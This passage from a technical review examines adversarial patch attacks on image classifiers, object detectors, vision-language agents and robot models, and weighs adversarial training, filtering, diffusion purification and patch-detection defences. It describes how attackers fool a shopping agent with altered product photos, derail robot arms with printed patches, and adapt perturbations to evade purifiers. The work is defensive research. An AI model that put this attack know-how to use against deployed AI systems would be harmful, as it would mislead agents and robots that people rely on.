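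Many newer systems use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. CLIP, a widely used example, was trained on pairs of images and captions to produce similar lists for a picture and text that describes it. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, also use CLIP's image encoder.

Researchers have adapted adversarial training to these encoders. FARE trains the encoder to give nearly the same output for an altered image as for the original, while TeCoA trains it to keep matching the altered image to the right text. Both partly protect against small changes. According to *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 was 70.6% accurate on clean images and 44.6% accurate under attacks of that size, but its accuracy fell to 18.6% at 4/255. *Dual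 Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that under attacks of 8/255, LLaVA failed almost completely with the original CLIP encoder but still wrote fairly good captions with a FARE encoder.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six robust CLIP encoders trained with FARE or TeCoA. One test set contains 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten word physically attached. The robust encoders identified only 31.6% of the objects, fewer than standard CLIP.

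A handwritten label is not a full adversarial patch, since nobody searched for the pattern that would do the most damage, so the result is indirect evidence about patches. The label probably works because CLIP learned to connect written words with what a picture shows. Jia and colleagues examined which parts of the image influenced the encoders and found that adversarial training spread this influence more evenly but did not remove the reliance on text. The result shows that an encoder can become more robust to small changes while remaining easy to mislead with a visible object that covers a small area.

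SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders trained on images and text, did best overall in these tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason. This is consistent with the strong results on ImageNet-Patch of networks trained on large datasets, but neither study isolates the effect of data from other differences between the models.

### When training on simplified attacks did carry over

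The best counterexample comes from malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied programs that detect malicious PDF files. These programs describe each file by a list of features, such as whether it contains a certain kind of object. A real attacker has to change the file itself while keeping the malicious code working. A simplified attack instead changes the numbers in the feature list directly, with a penalty based on the L2 size of the change, and may produce a list that no working file could have.

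Tong and colleagues trained detectors on the simplified attack and then tested them with EvadeML. This program inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, and checks in a sealed environment that the result is still malicious. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | No defence | Trained on simplified attack | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
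| SL2013 (file structure) | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R (file content) | 2 | 100 | 96 |

Training on the simplified attack carried over completely for PDFRate-R and partly for the other two detectors. A fourth detector resisted EvadeML without any defence. Wu and colleagues were therefore right to cite this study as a success for norm-based training, but the success depended on the detector's features.

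Tong and colleagues then improved the simplified attack by forbidding changes to a few features that malicious code needs in order to work. SL2013 has eight such features out of 6,087, and Hidost has seven out of 961. With this restriction, the scores rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost.

They also found that training only on one realistic attack, EvadeML, often left detectors helpless against other realistic attacks. Most of these detectors scored 0% against one called MalGAN, while those trained on the restricted simplified attack scored 100%. Training on a simplified attack can evidently protect against more than training on a specific one, if the simplification leaves out the right details. Rectangle training is somewhat similar because it ignores what eyeglass frames and stickers look like but keeps the fact that they cover a small area.

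The malware result is less encouraging for defences built around invisible changes, because training could include large changes to a few features, which an L-infinity bound of 8/255 rules out. In SL2013 and Hidost, every feature is either 0 or 1, so any change to a feature is as large as it can be. PDFRate-R uses a continuous scale, but moving one feature by 10 standard deviations added a penalty of only 0.5. The study shows that an L2 penalty can be a good stand-in for a real attack, but not that training on faint changes protects against strong ones.

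*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested on three tasks whether training on unrealistic attacks generally protects against realistic ones. Using unrealistic attacks would make training faster, since realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce an example. Training on unrealistic attacks protected effectively against realistic ones when the task was detecting networks of hijacked computers. It gave little or no protection in classifying text and detecting malicious Windows programs, and generating more unrealistic examples didn't change this.

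To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured the direction and distance each attack moved an example, with the distance taken relative to that of the nearest ordinary example in the attacker's target class. Training on unrealistic attacks helped when they resembled realistic ones in both direction and distance. In the malware task, the unrealistic attacks moved examples in different directions and much less far.

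Nobody appears to have made these measurements for image patches. But a patch is a larger and more concentrated change than an invisible perturbation, so the rule would predict that these defences give limited protection against patches at best, and that training on rectangles works better, as it did for Wu and colleagues.

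## Can filtering remove a patch, and what does it cost on ordinary images?

Filtering suits anyone who cannot retrain a model, and the simplest filters need very little computing power. But filters also alter ordinary photographs, which lowers the model's accuracy on them.

### How filters disturb a faint pattern

JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

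Suppose that one pattern has strength 43 and the step is 20, so JPEG stores 40. If a faint change raises the strength to 48, JPEG still stores 40 and the change disappears. If a bright sticker raises it to 103, JPEG stores 100 and the change survives. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, give the general condition. Rounding erases a change d when

|d| < Q/2 − |r|

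where Q is the step and r is the distance between the clean strength and its rounded value. In the example, this covers any change smaller than 7. The share of changes that should disappear by this rule was only weakly correlated with accuracy under attack (0.19 and 0.26 in two tasks), so rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect.

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a faint checkerboard raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 brightness steps, averaging over 3 by 3 pixels leaves less than 1 step of it, because the rises and falls nearly cancel. The same blur softens only the edges of a plain shape 20 pixels wide.

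In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, added noise leaves the attacker's contribution to the score unchanged on average. Any benefit must come from real networks behaving less regularly than this model, so that a perturbation fitted to exact pixel values may stop working when all the values shift a little.

JPEG and blurring work best when the perturbation is both faint and fine-grained. A faint change spread evenly over a JPEG block can survive compression. For example, brightening every pixel in the block by 8 steps changes its DC coefficient, which represents the block's average brightness, by 64, and that is too much for rounding to remove at ordinary quality settings.

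### Why a printed patch is harder to disturb

A patch that works in the physical world has already withstood changes similar to filtering. Printers reproduce a limited range of colours, distance and poor focus blur the pattern, sensors add noise, and many cameras compress the image. A pattern that still works after all this probably relies on large shapes and strong contrasts. Compressing or blurring the photograph again mostly repeats the same losses. This is a reason to expect mild filters to fail, but it doesn't apply to filters that degrade the image more than the camera did.

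Lin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by preparing for such losses, although they used digital images. They built a shopping agent that uses a vision-language model to pick the product the user asked for from a web page showing five. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks that product instead. To imitate what websites do to uploaded pictures, they halved the resolution of the altered photographs, compressed them at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged them again.

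Smooth perturbations that were not designed to withstand this processing fooled the agent on 41 of 60 pages before the processing was applied and on 2 afterwards. Perturbations designed to withstand compression, rescaling, noise and blur fooled the agent on 37 pages before and 31 afterwards.

Preparing for the filter also helped attackers who made only faint changes. In a second task, the model answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when the attacker also prepared for qualities as low as 10, still far above the 22.8% without a filter.

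Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested mild filters on an actual patch used against a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker saw only the first 30 frames of a simulated task, such as putting a soup tin in a basket, and then placed one fixed patch in the scene. The robot failed in 81.0% of runs without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2% with a blur of radius 2. The attack was not designed to withstand either filter.

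These failure rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway, and Wang and colleagues did not run the filters on unpatched scenes. The filters may therefore have had almost no effect, or they may have stopped some attacks while causing new failures.

They also printed a patch 18 cm square, mounted it facing the overhead camera of a real robot arm, and ran 50 trials per task in each condition. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of trials without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58% of trials without the patch and 8% with it. The patch clearly still worked after being printed and viewed through a camera, but the trial did not include a filter. There was also no ordinary printed picture for comparison, so part of the drop may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

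Even faint patterns can survive changes to the image. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) rotated, rescaled and brightened or darkened images that attackers had changed by at most 16/255. The model's error rate fell from 49.5% to 42.2% for one attack but rose from 55.2% to 58.2% for another, while its error rate on unattacked images stayed at about 32%.

### DiffPure and the choice of noise level

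DiffPure, a purifier that Nie and colleagues published in 2022, rebuilds the photograph with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. It first computes

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here x is the input image, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level t rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, each making the image more like the model's training photographs.

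At a = 0.8, the image keeps 89% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. After the loss of contrast, a faint change of 8/255 amounts to 0.06 on this scale, about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation. A patch that changes a pixel by half the available range shifts it by 0.89, about twice the standard deviation. Averaging over neighbouring pixels widens this gap. Over a plain area of 10 by 10 pixels, it reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.045 and leaves the patch's change at 0.89, while a fine-grained faint pattern cancels out.

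To hide the plain area as well, a has to fall to about 0.01, where the area's change and the averaged noise are both about 0.1. But an eye, a wheel or a letter of the same size and contrast would then be just as hard to make out.

In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed this conflict when they ran a diffusion model on patched images at four noise levels. The patch remained at 0.15 and 0.5, and the picture lost its overall structure at 0.7 and 0.9. They concluded that no noise level both removes a patch and preserves the image.

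They then measured accuracy on 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier recognised correctly. The table gives percentages for two classifiers. The patches were made using Brown and colleagues' method and designed with knowledge of each filter.

| Filter | Inception-v3, clean | Inception-v3, patched | Swin-S, clean | Swin-S, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
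| JPEG | 48.8 | 0.4 | 85.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothing | 72.7 | 1.2 | 86.3 | 2.3 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 74.6 | 18.4 |

JPEG compression and smoothing greatly reduced accuracy on clean images and gave practically no protection. DiffPure protected slightly better, but it caused errors on between a quarter and a third of the clean images. JPEG lowered clean accuracy by 51 points on one classifier and 15 on the other, so the drop measured on one model is a poor guide to the drop on another.

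Filtering can even help the attacker. In another test, the attacker could choose only where to place realistic stickers. Inception-v3 recognised 39.8% of the stickered images without a filter but only 13.3% after JPEG compression, presumably because it removed detail the classifier needed.

A purifier might stop a patch from working without removing it, because the patch's effect on a network may depend on fine details inside it. The purifier could spoil those details and still leave an obvious coloured square in the picture. The usual intuition for these failures, that a patch is as large and as strongly contrasted as real objects, therefore doesn't prove that purifiers must fail. Lin and colleagues found something similar with their smooth perturbations. After one purifier had processed the page, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the photograph, yet the agent usually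 chose the right product. A defender therefore cannot judge a purifier by whether the patch is still visible.

### How DIFFender uses the patch that remains

Kang, Dong and colleagues noticed that at a noise level of about 0.5 the diffusion model restored the background well but struggled with the patch, and that repeated attempts gave different results there. Their defence, DIFFender, uses this disagreement to find the patch:

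1. Add noise to the image at level 0.5.
2. Predict the clean image in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other, repeat the process three times and average the differences.
4. Mark the pixels where the average difference exceeds a threshold, then smooth and slightly enlarge the marked region.
5. Use the diffusion model to paint new content into the marked region.

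The search can use blurry single-step predictions because it uses only the differences between them. Full-quality restoration takes several times as long, but DIFFender runs it only after finding a patch.

In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, a longer paper from the same group, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) offer two possible explanations for the disagreement. A patch may be far more intricate than anything in real photographs, or it may be an ordinary sticker in a place where stickers don't normally appear. In either case, the diffusion model has seen little like it in training. Other defences look for different clues, some of which may be weaker when the patch looks ordinary.

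With DIFFender, Inception-v3 classified 91.4% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 88.3% under the patch attack that reduced DiffPure to 10.5%, and 71.9% under a second attack, LaVAN, for which DiffPure scored 15.2%. Part of this performance came from prompts that Kang, Dong and colleagues had tuned on eight images attacked by the first method. With empty prompts, accuracy under that attack fell from 88.3% to 76.4%. Filling the marked region with black instead of repainting it lowered clean accuracy from 91.4% to 86.3%.

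On Swin-S, DIFFender was 94.5% accurate under the first attack and 93.8% accurate on clean images, a difference of about four images. Since the attack didn't lower accuracy at all, it was probably not the strongest one available. Differentiating through a randomised defence that includes a threshold is difficult, and the attack ran for only 100 steps.

The group also put stickers on real objects of ten kinds and filmed them from several angles and distances. Depending on the viewpoint, Inception-v3 recognised the object in 28.9% to 41.8% of the frames without DIFFender and 73.8% to 80.9% with it. The stickers appear to have come from an attack on the undefended classifier, so this trial probably did not test DIFFender against a printed patch designed to evade it.

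### Purifiers on a shopping agent's screen

In the shopping task of Lin and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel value in one product photograph by up to 64/255. The change is visible and, like a patch, covers only a small area, about 6% of the page. But it can shift a value by only a quarter of the range, whereas a patch can replace the value altogether. Two people could identify the altered products just as well as the clean ones.

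Lin and colleagues measured how much each filter lowered accuracy on 200 clean pages and how accurate the agent was on 60 attacked pages, scoring each filter on the most harmful of eight prepared perturbations. JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and left the agent 40.0% accurate under attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and left the agent 39.6% accurate under attack. Without a filter, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 attacked pages, so its accuracy was at most 28.3%.

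Purification did much better. At noise level 0.2, it kept accuracy under attack at 85.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.0 points. Raising the noise level to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack to 88.3%, but the loss on ordinary images grew to 7.0 points. At 0.4, accuracy under attack fell to 81.7% and the loss on ordinary images reached 15.5 points.

The contrast with DIFFender's finding makes sense if the purifier can only recover content that is still in the image. A bounded change leaves the original product there, so the diffusion model can recover its appearance, but an opaque patch replaces the pixels it covers.

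#### Does selective treatment save accuracy?

A purifier called Divide-and-Conquer is designed to reduce the loss of performance on ordinary images. It adds strong noise (level 0.4) only where the vision model's internal activity is highest, and weaker noise (level 0.2) everywhere else. Lin and colleagues tested it with and without this selection.

| Noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
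|---|---|---|
| Strong in selected areas, weak elsewhere | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Weak everywhere | 90.25 | 84.2 |
| Strong everywhere | 81.5 | 80.8 |

Selection preserves no more clean accuracy than weak noise everywhere, though it preserves 8.5 points more than strong noise everywhere. Under attack, selection appeared to add 3.3 points on these 60 pages and 1.6 on a separate set of 273, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

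Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise to use for each image. When the attacker added a smooth visible perturbation, SSNI's estimate rose by only about 1%, so it used too little noise. Accuracy under attack was 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount. The estimator treated the large smooth change as ordinary picture content, as the intuition about patches would predict.

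Lin and colleagues also found that, on clean pages, purifying only the product photographs lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photographs lowered it by only 0.8 points. The agent bases its choice on the photographs, which is also why the attacker alters them. A defender therefore avoids little of the accuracy loss by leaving the background unpurified.

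#### Small text and repeated copies

How much a purifier lowers scores on clean images also depends on how the defender runs it. Many diffusion models work on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so earlier purifiers shrank every input to that size. This made small letters unreadable, which lowered scores on the questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. When the full-size image was purified in overlapping tiles instead, scores fell by 4.0 points.

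That lower figure required a majority vote over 20 purified copies. When the researchers averaged the scores of four copies instead, the loss on ordinary images was 10.8 points. Each copy took 1.41 seconds on a data-centre GPU, so making 20 copies one after another would take about 28 seconds per photograph. That may be acceptable for a shopping agent, but it is too slow for a robot arm that needs several decisions a second.

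### When the attacker allows for the filter

In the shopping-task attacks described so far, the attacker knew the agent's model but not the filter. Lin and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which repeatedly passed the altered page through the defence and adjusted the perturbation based on the result.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Filter unknown to attacker (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
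| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Purification, level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, levels 0.4 and 0.2 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, levels 0.4 and 0.3 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG and noise lost most of their protective effect. Purification kept more of its benefit, and raising its weaker noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 looks worthwhile, since it gains 23 points under the adaptive attack and lowers performance on clean images by another 2.3 points.

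That gain in robustness may shrink under a longer attack. The adaptive attack ran for 60 steps. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart, which lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for purification at level 0.2 and by 2.5 points for the weaker version of Divide-and-Conquer. They did not report this check for the stronger version. They describe all their adaptive figures as upper bounds on true robustness.

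Doubling the perturbation limit to 128/255 on ten pages reduced accuracy to 35% with purification at level 0.2 and to 30% with the weaker Divide-and-Conquer. Ten pages are too few to estimate the drop precisely, but the drop itself matters for patches, which have no such limit. A purifier's score against bounded changes, even visible ones, may therefore overstate its protection against a patch.

### A patch remover and a frequency filter on the same attacks

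A defence against patches and a defence against faint changes might each do well against its own kind of attack. RedPhys, a test platform by Lou and colleagues, has most of what is needed to check this. It includes 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next or whether a robot has grasped an object. Attackers prepare altered images using other models, without access to the 13 vision-language models being tested.

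On nine of these models, Lou and colleagues tested a patch remover called PAD and a purifier called FreqPure, which corrects the image's frequency content while a diffusion model removes noise. Against FOA, an attack that changes the whole image by at most 16/255, the error rate was 48.1% without a defence, 47.8% with PAD and 42.4% with FreqPure. As expected, PAD hardly helped, because there was no patch to find.

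The opposite comparison would test whether the frequency filter fails on a confined attack and the patch remover succeeds. Lou and colleagues included a confined attack, PhysPatch, but did not test any defence against it. A defence would have had little to correct, because the attack had almost no effect on average. Its average "success rate" was 33.0%, but that figure counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made without an attack, and the average error rate on clean images was 32.9%. The platform also limited PhysPatch's changes to 16/255, so the attack combined the small area of a patch with the faintness of an invisible perturbation.

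FOA raised the error rate about 15 points above the clean rate, and the frequency filter removed 5.7 of those points, a little over a third. The filter may have blocked more of the attack than this while causing some errors of its own, but Lou and colleagues did not report its effect on clean images.

Visible content was harder to filter out. When the attacker supplied misleading words as an additional image, the frequency filter reduced the error rate only from 49.1% to 48.7%. The filter would have to make the words unreadable to stop this attack, which could also obscure other words in the scene that the model may need to read.

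### Cost and gain together

The table shows how much filtering lowers accuracy on ordinary images and how much it raises accuracy under attack, both in percentage points. A dash means the researchers did not report the figure. The gains for the shopping page are minimums, because accuracy without a filter was at most 28.3%. For the robot, the gain is the increase in completed tasks.

| Filter | Strength | Test | Clean cost | Gain, filter unknown to attacker | Gain, adaptive attack |
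|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | – | Patch, Inception-v3 | 51.2 | – | 0.4 |
| Smoothing | – | Patch, Inception-v3 | 27.3 | – | 1.2 |
| DiffPure | – | Patch, Inception-v3 | 34.8 | – | 10.5 |
| DIFFender | Level 0.5 for the search | Patch, Inception-v3 | 8.6 | – | 88.3 |
| JPEG | Quality 60 | Patch, simulated robot | – | 1.8 | – |
| Blur | Radius 2 | Patch, simulated robot | – | 0.8 | – |
| JPEG | Quality 60 | Shopping page, 64/255 | 3.0 | over 11 | – |
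| JPEG | Quality 10 | Shopping page, 64/255 | 7.5 | about 40 | – |
| Noise | 16/255 | Shopping page, 64/255 | 3.4 | over 11 | – |
| Purification | Level 0.2 | Shopping page, 64/255 | 4.0 | over 56 | – |
| FreqPure | – | Whole image, 16/255 | – | 5.7 | – |
| PAD | – | Whole image, 16/255 | – | 0.3 | – |

The last column is empty for the shopping page because Lin and colleagues did not report how the same adaptive procedure affected an agent without a filter.

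In the tests with real patches, only DIFFender gained much more protection than it lost in performance on ordinary images, and it treats a region it has found instead of filtering the whole image. Whole-image filters made large gains only in the shopping-page test, where the attacker's changes were limited and the product remained recognisable. Stronger compression helped there, but at quality 10 it protected less than purification at level 0.2 and reduced performance on ordinary images more.

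A filter is worth using only if attacks occur often enough for its protection to outweigh the performance loss on ordinary images. Nobody can yet calculate that break-even rate for the robot, because the loss from its two filters is unknown.

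## Is a patch that looks ordinary harder to find and remove?

Defences that find and remove patches, such as DIFFender, rely on some clue that distinguishes a patch from the rest of the scene. An attacker may be able to eliminate that clue by making the patch look like an ordinary picture.

### What find-and-remove defences look for

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine find-and-remove defences, which use quite different clues.

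LGS (local gradients smoothing) relies on sharp texture. It measures how much brightness changes from one pixel to the next and smooths the areas where the changes are strongest, on the assumption that patches vary more harshly than real scenes. Jedi relies on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values are. For a small window of the image, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A perfectly plain surface has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has 8. The two clues can disagree. Black and white stripes have the sharpest possible edges but an entropy of only 1 bit, so LGS would probably mark them and Jedi would not.

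SAC (segment and complete) finds patches with a segmenter, a network that labels each pixel as patch or not patch, trained on images with known patches. Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard also learn from examples, but they draw a box around the patch, like object detectors.

PAD, the patch remover that Lou and colleagues tested, needs no training on patches. It looks for a region that seems unrelated to its surroundings by measuring how much neighbouring regions have in common and how each responds to compression. It then traces the edge of the suspicious region with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects.

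NutNet splits the image into blocks and rebuilds each one with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again. It trains the autoencoder to rebuild clean images well and everything else badly, so a large difference between a block and its rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, suggests a patch. DIFFender similarly treats disagreement between a diffusion model's predictions as a sign of a patch. Zmask detects image regions that cause unusually strong activity inside the attacked network.

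The naturalistic patches in the benchmark are pictures of dogs. The attacker picks from the pictures that an image generator can produce instead of choosing each pixel freely. Fur has much the same texture and entropy as many other things in photographs, which leaves LGS and Jedi with a weaker signal. A segmenter trained on garish patches may not recognise a dog as a patch, and an autoencoder may reconstruct the dog quite well. PAD's clue should weaken least, since a picture of a dog still has little to do with the wearer's coat around it.

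This restriction can also weaken the attack, because the most harmful pattern for a given network may not look like a dog or anything else the generator can produce.

### The benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on object detectors, which find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. They made 94 patches using 13 attacks against 11 detectors, then put each patch into 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. The attacker knew everything about the detector but, in the main test, did not design the patch to evade the defence. Most of the patches were designed to hide people from the detector, so the researchers placed a copy on every person in each photograph.

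They scored the results by average precision (AP), which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. The table gives the average AP for people across the 11 detectors and the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack. The clean figures come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

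| Defence | AP lost on clean images | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 3.3 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 1.3 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 0.0 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 6.1 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 0.0 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 0.0 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 4.8 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 1.7 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 6.2 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Without a defence, AP was 92.7 on clean images, and Zheng and colleagues give 30.7 for images with patches. The 30.7 figure is lower than the undefended AP for any of the five attacks they list separately, so it may describe the most damaging patches rather than the average one. Subtracting it from the averages in the table could therefore exaggerate the benefit.

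The three defences trained on examples of patches barely reduce performance on clean images, presumably because they seldom mark anything in a picture without a patch. NutNet and LGS sometimes mark the background as a patch. PAD reduces performance on clean images only slightly, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, while NutNet takes less than a tenth of a second.

The results for DIFFender and LGS may not reflect the original designs. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt parts of it from its description. They also changed LGS to cover the marked areas instead of smoothing them, because many newer patches are already smooth. The other two defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, and Zheng and colleagues tested them separately under tighter limits on the attack.

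### Are the dog patches harder to stop?

Zheng and colleagues reported separate results for six of the defences against three conspicuous patches and two naturalistic ones that look like dogs, GNAP and DM-NAP. SAC barely helped against the naturalistic patches, changing AP by −0.01 points for GNAP and 0.19 points for DM-NAP, compared with gains of 12 to 18 points for the conspicuous patches. The other defences also gained fewer points against the naturalistic patches, and DIFFender lowered AP by about 6 points for GNAP.

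However, the dog patches lowered AP much less than the conspicuous ones. Without any defence, AP was 73.48 with GNAP and 71.23 with DM-NAP, compared with 33.89 to 44.41 for the conspicuous patches, so a defence against the dog patches had only about 20 points to recover. The table shows the average AP for each kind of patch and roughly what share of the lost AP each defence recovered, with the loss measured from the clean AP of 92.7.

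| Defence | AP, conspicuous | AP, naturalistic | Loss recovered, conspicuous (%) | Loss recovered, naturalistic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 72.4 | – | – |
| SAC | 53.3 | 72.4 | 28 | 0 |
| PAD | 71.6 | 83.9 | 61 | 57 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 59.3 | 73.8 | 39 | 7 |
| NAPGuard | 73.9 | 77.6 | 65 | 26 |
| DIFFender | 53.1 | 69.8 | 27 | −13 |
| NutNet | 73.5 | 80.9 | 65 | 42 |

The naturalistic patches, which look like dogs, were harder to remove for nearly every defence. But for five of the six defences, all except NAPGuard, the defended detector's AP was still higher with either dog patch than with any of the conspicuous patches. The conspicuous patches were therefore the greater threat to an unattended camera in this test. This may change where a guard or passer-by would take down a garish patch but leave a picture of a dog.

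The benchmark also measured how much the area each defence marked overlapped with the actual patches, as a share of the total area the two covered. SAC's overlap was 21% to 32% for the conspicuous patches but only 0.1% for GNAP and 1.3% for DM-NAP, so it hardly ever found the dogs. NAPGuard's overlap fell from 49% to 77% for the conspicuous patches to 11% for GNAP and 35% for DM-NAP. PAD's barely changed, at 21% to 24% for the conspicuous patches and 25% and 19% for the dogs. These results are what one would expect if a picture of a dog looks ordinary in itself but still looks out of place on a coat.

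PAD's overlap is low because it marks a lot of background as well as the patch, but it can still protect well, since blacking out a piece of wall does little harm when the detector's job is to find people. The most precise defence therefore may not protect the detector best. NAPGuard located patches most precisely, while NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks.

This breakdown leaves out LGS, Jedi and Zmask, so it doesn't test the texture and entropy clues, which a natural appearance should weaken most directly.

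The dog patches may also be weak only on this task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made natural-looking patches against OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model to which they had full access. All simulated runs failed with these patches in view, as they did with a well-known noise-like attack. With an ordinary picture in view, 39.5% of runs failed. A real robot arm also stopped when a printed patch came into view and resumed when someone took the patch away.

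Neither team asked people how suspicious the patches looked. Zheng and colleagues classed patches as naturalistic based on how the attacks produce them, and Han and colleagues scored appearance with six automatic measures of image quality. Such measures can show that a patch has soft edges and resembles a photograph, but not whether a shopper would be suspicious of a stranger with a picture of a Pomeranian on his chest.

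### Why do the defences miss them?

NAPGuard suggests that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its high frequencies, which are the fine details in an image, and that in a naturalistic patch these details resemble those of the surroundings. A defence that looks for unusual detail would then miss the patch.

Zheng and colleagues disagree. They plotted the strength of each frequency in the two kinds of patch and found little difference at high frequencies. They propose that the defences fail because naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution than the patches the defences were designed to handle.

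To support this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features that a trained network extracts from them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Each μ is the average of the features in one collection, and each Σ describes how those features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 0 for identical distributions and larger for less similar ones. The table gives this score for four kinds of patch, each compared with the conspicuous T-SEA patch. Each row covers patches made against a different detector.

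| Detector | AdvPatch (conspicuous) | TC-EGA (conspicuous) | GNAP (dog) | DM-NAP (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDETR | 61 | 97 | 119 | 107 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57 | 75 | 149 | 155 |
| YOLOv2 | 63 | 163 | 90 | 184 |

For the first two detectors, the dog patches are further away than the other patches. For YOLOv2, the natural-looking GNAP is closer to T-SEA than the conspicuous TC-EGA is, so a patch that looks natural does not necessarily have a more unusual distribution than a conspicuous one.

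Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that TC-EGA is an exception, but it supports their argument. With NAPGuard defending YOLOv2, AP was 72.87 for T-SEA and 68.44 for AdvPatch, but 55.92 for DM-NAP and 47.48 for TC-EGA. AP was lowest for the two patches that were far from the rest, although only one of them depicted a dog.

The distances from clean images fit the distribution argument less well. For Faster R-CNN, the two dog patches were further from clean images (156 and 159) than any of the conspicuous patches (91 to 127). A defence that flags whatever differs from clean images should have found the dogs more easily. NutNet is meant to work this way, yet it recovered a smaller share of the loss for the dogs than for the conspicuous patches. The distribution argument is therefore more convincing for defences that learned from examples of patches than for those built around clean images.

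Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained simple classifiers to tell patched photographs from clean ones, using ten conspicuous patches published by Pintor and colleagues. The best classifier was about 99% accurate when tested on the same patch it was trained on. When classifiers were trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another. Even a patch that doesn't look natural can evidently escape a detector that wasn't trained on similar ones.

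The evidence favours unfamiliarity over fine detail as the main cause, at least for learned defences. It doesn't rule out fine detail, because a plot of frequency strength doesn't show where in the image the detail lies or how it is arranged. A patch could have as much fine detail as another and still blend in better.

#### Does retraining fix it?

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more kinds of patch should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on part of their dataset, and the table shows AP before and after retraining.

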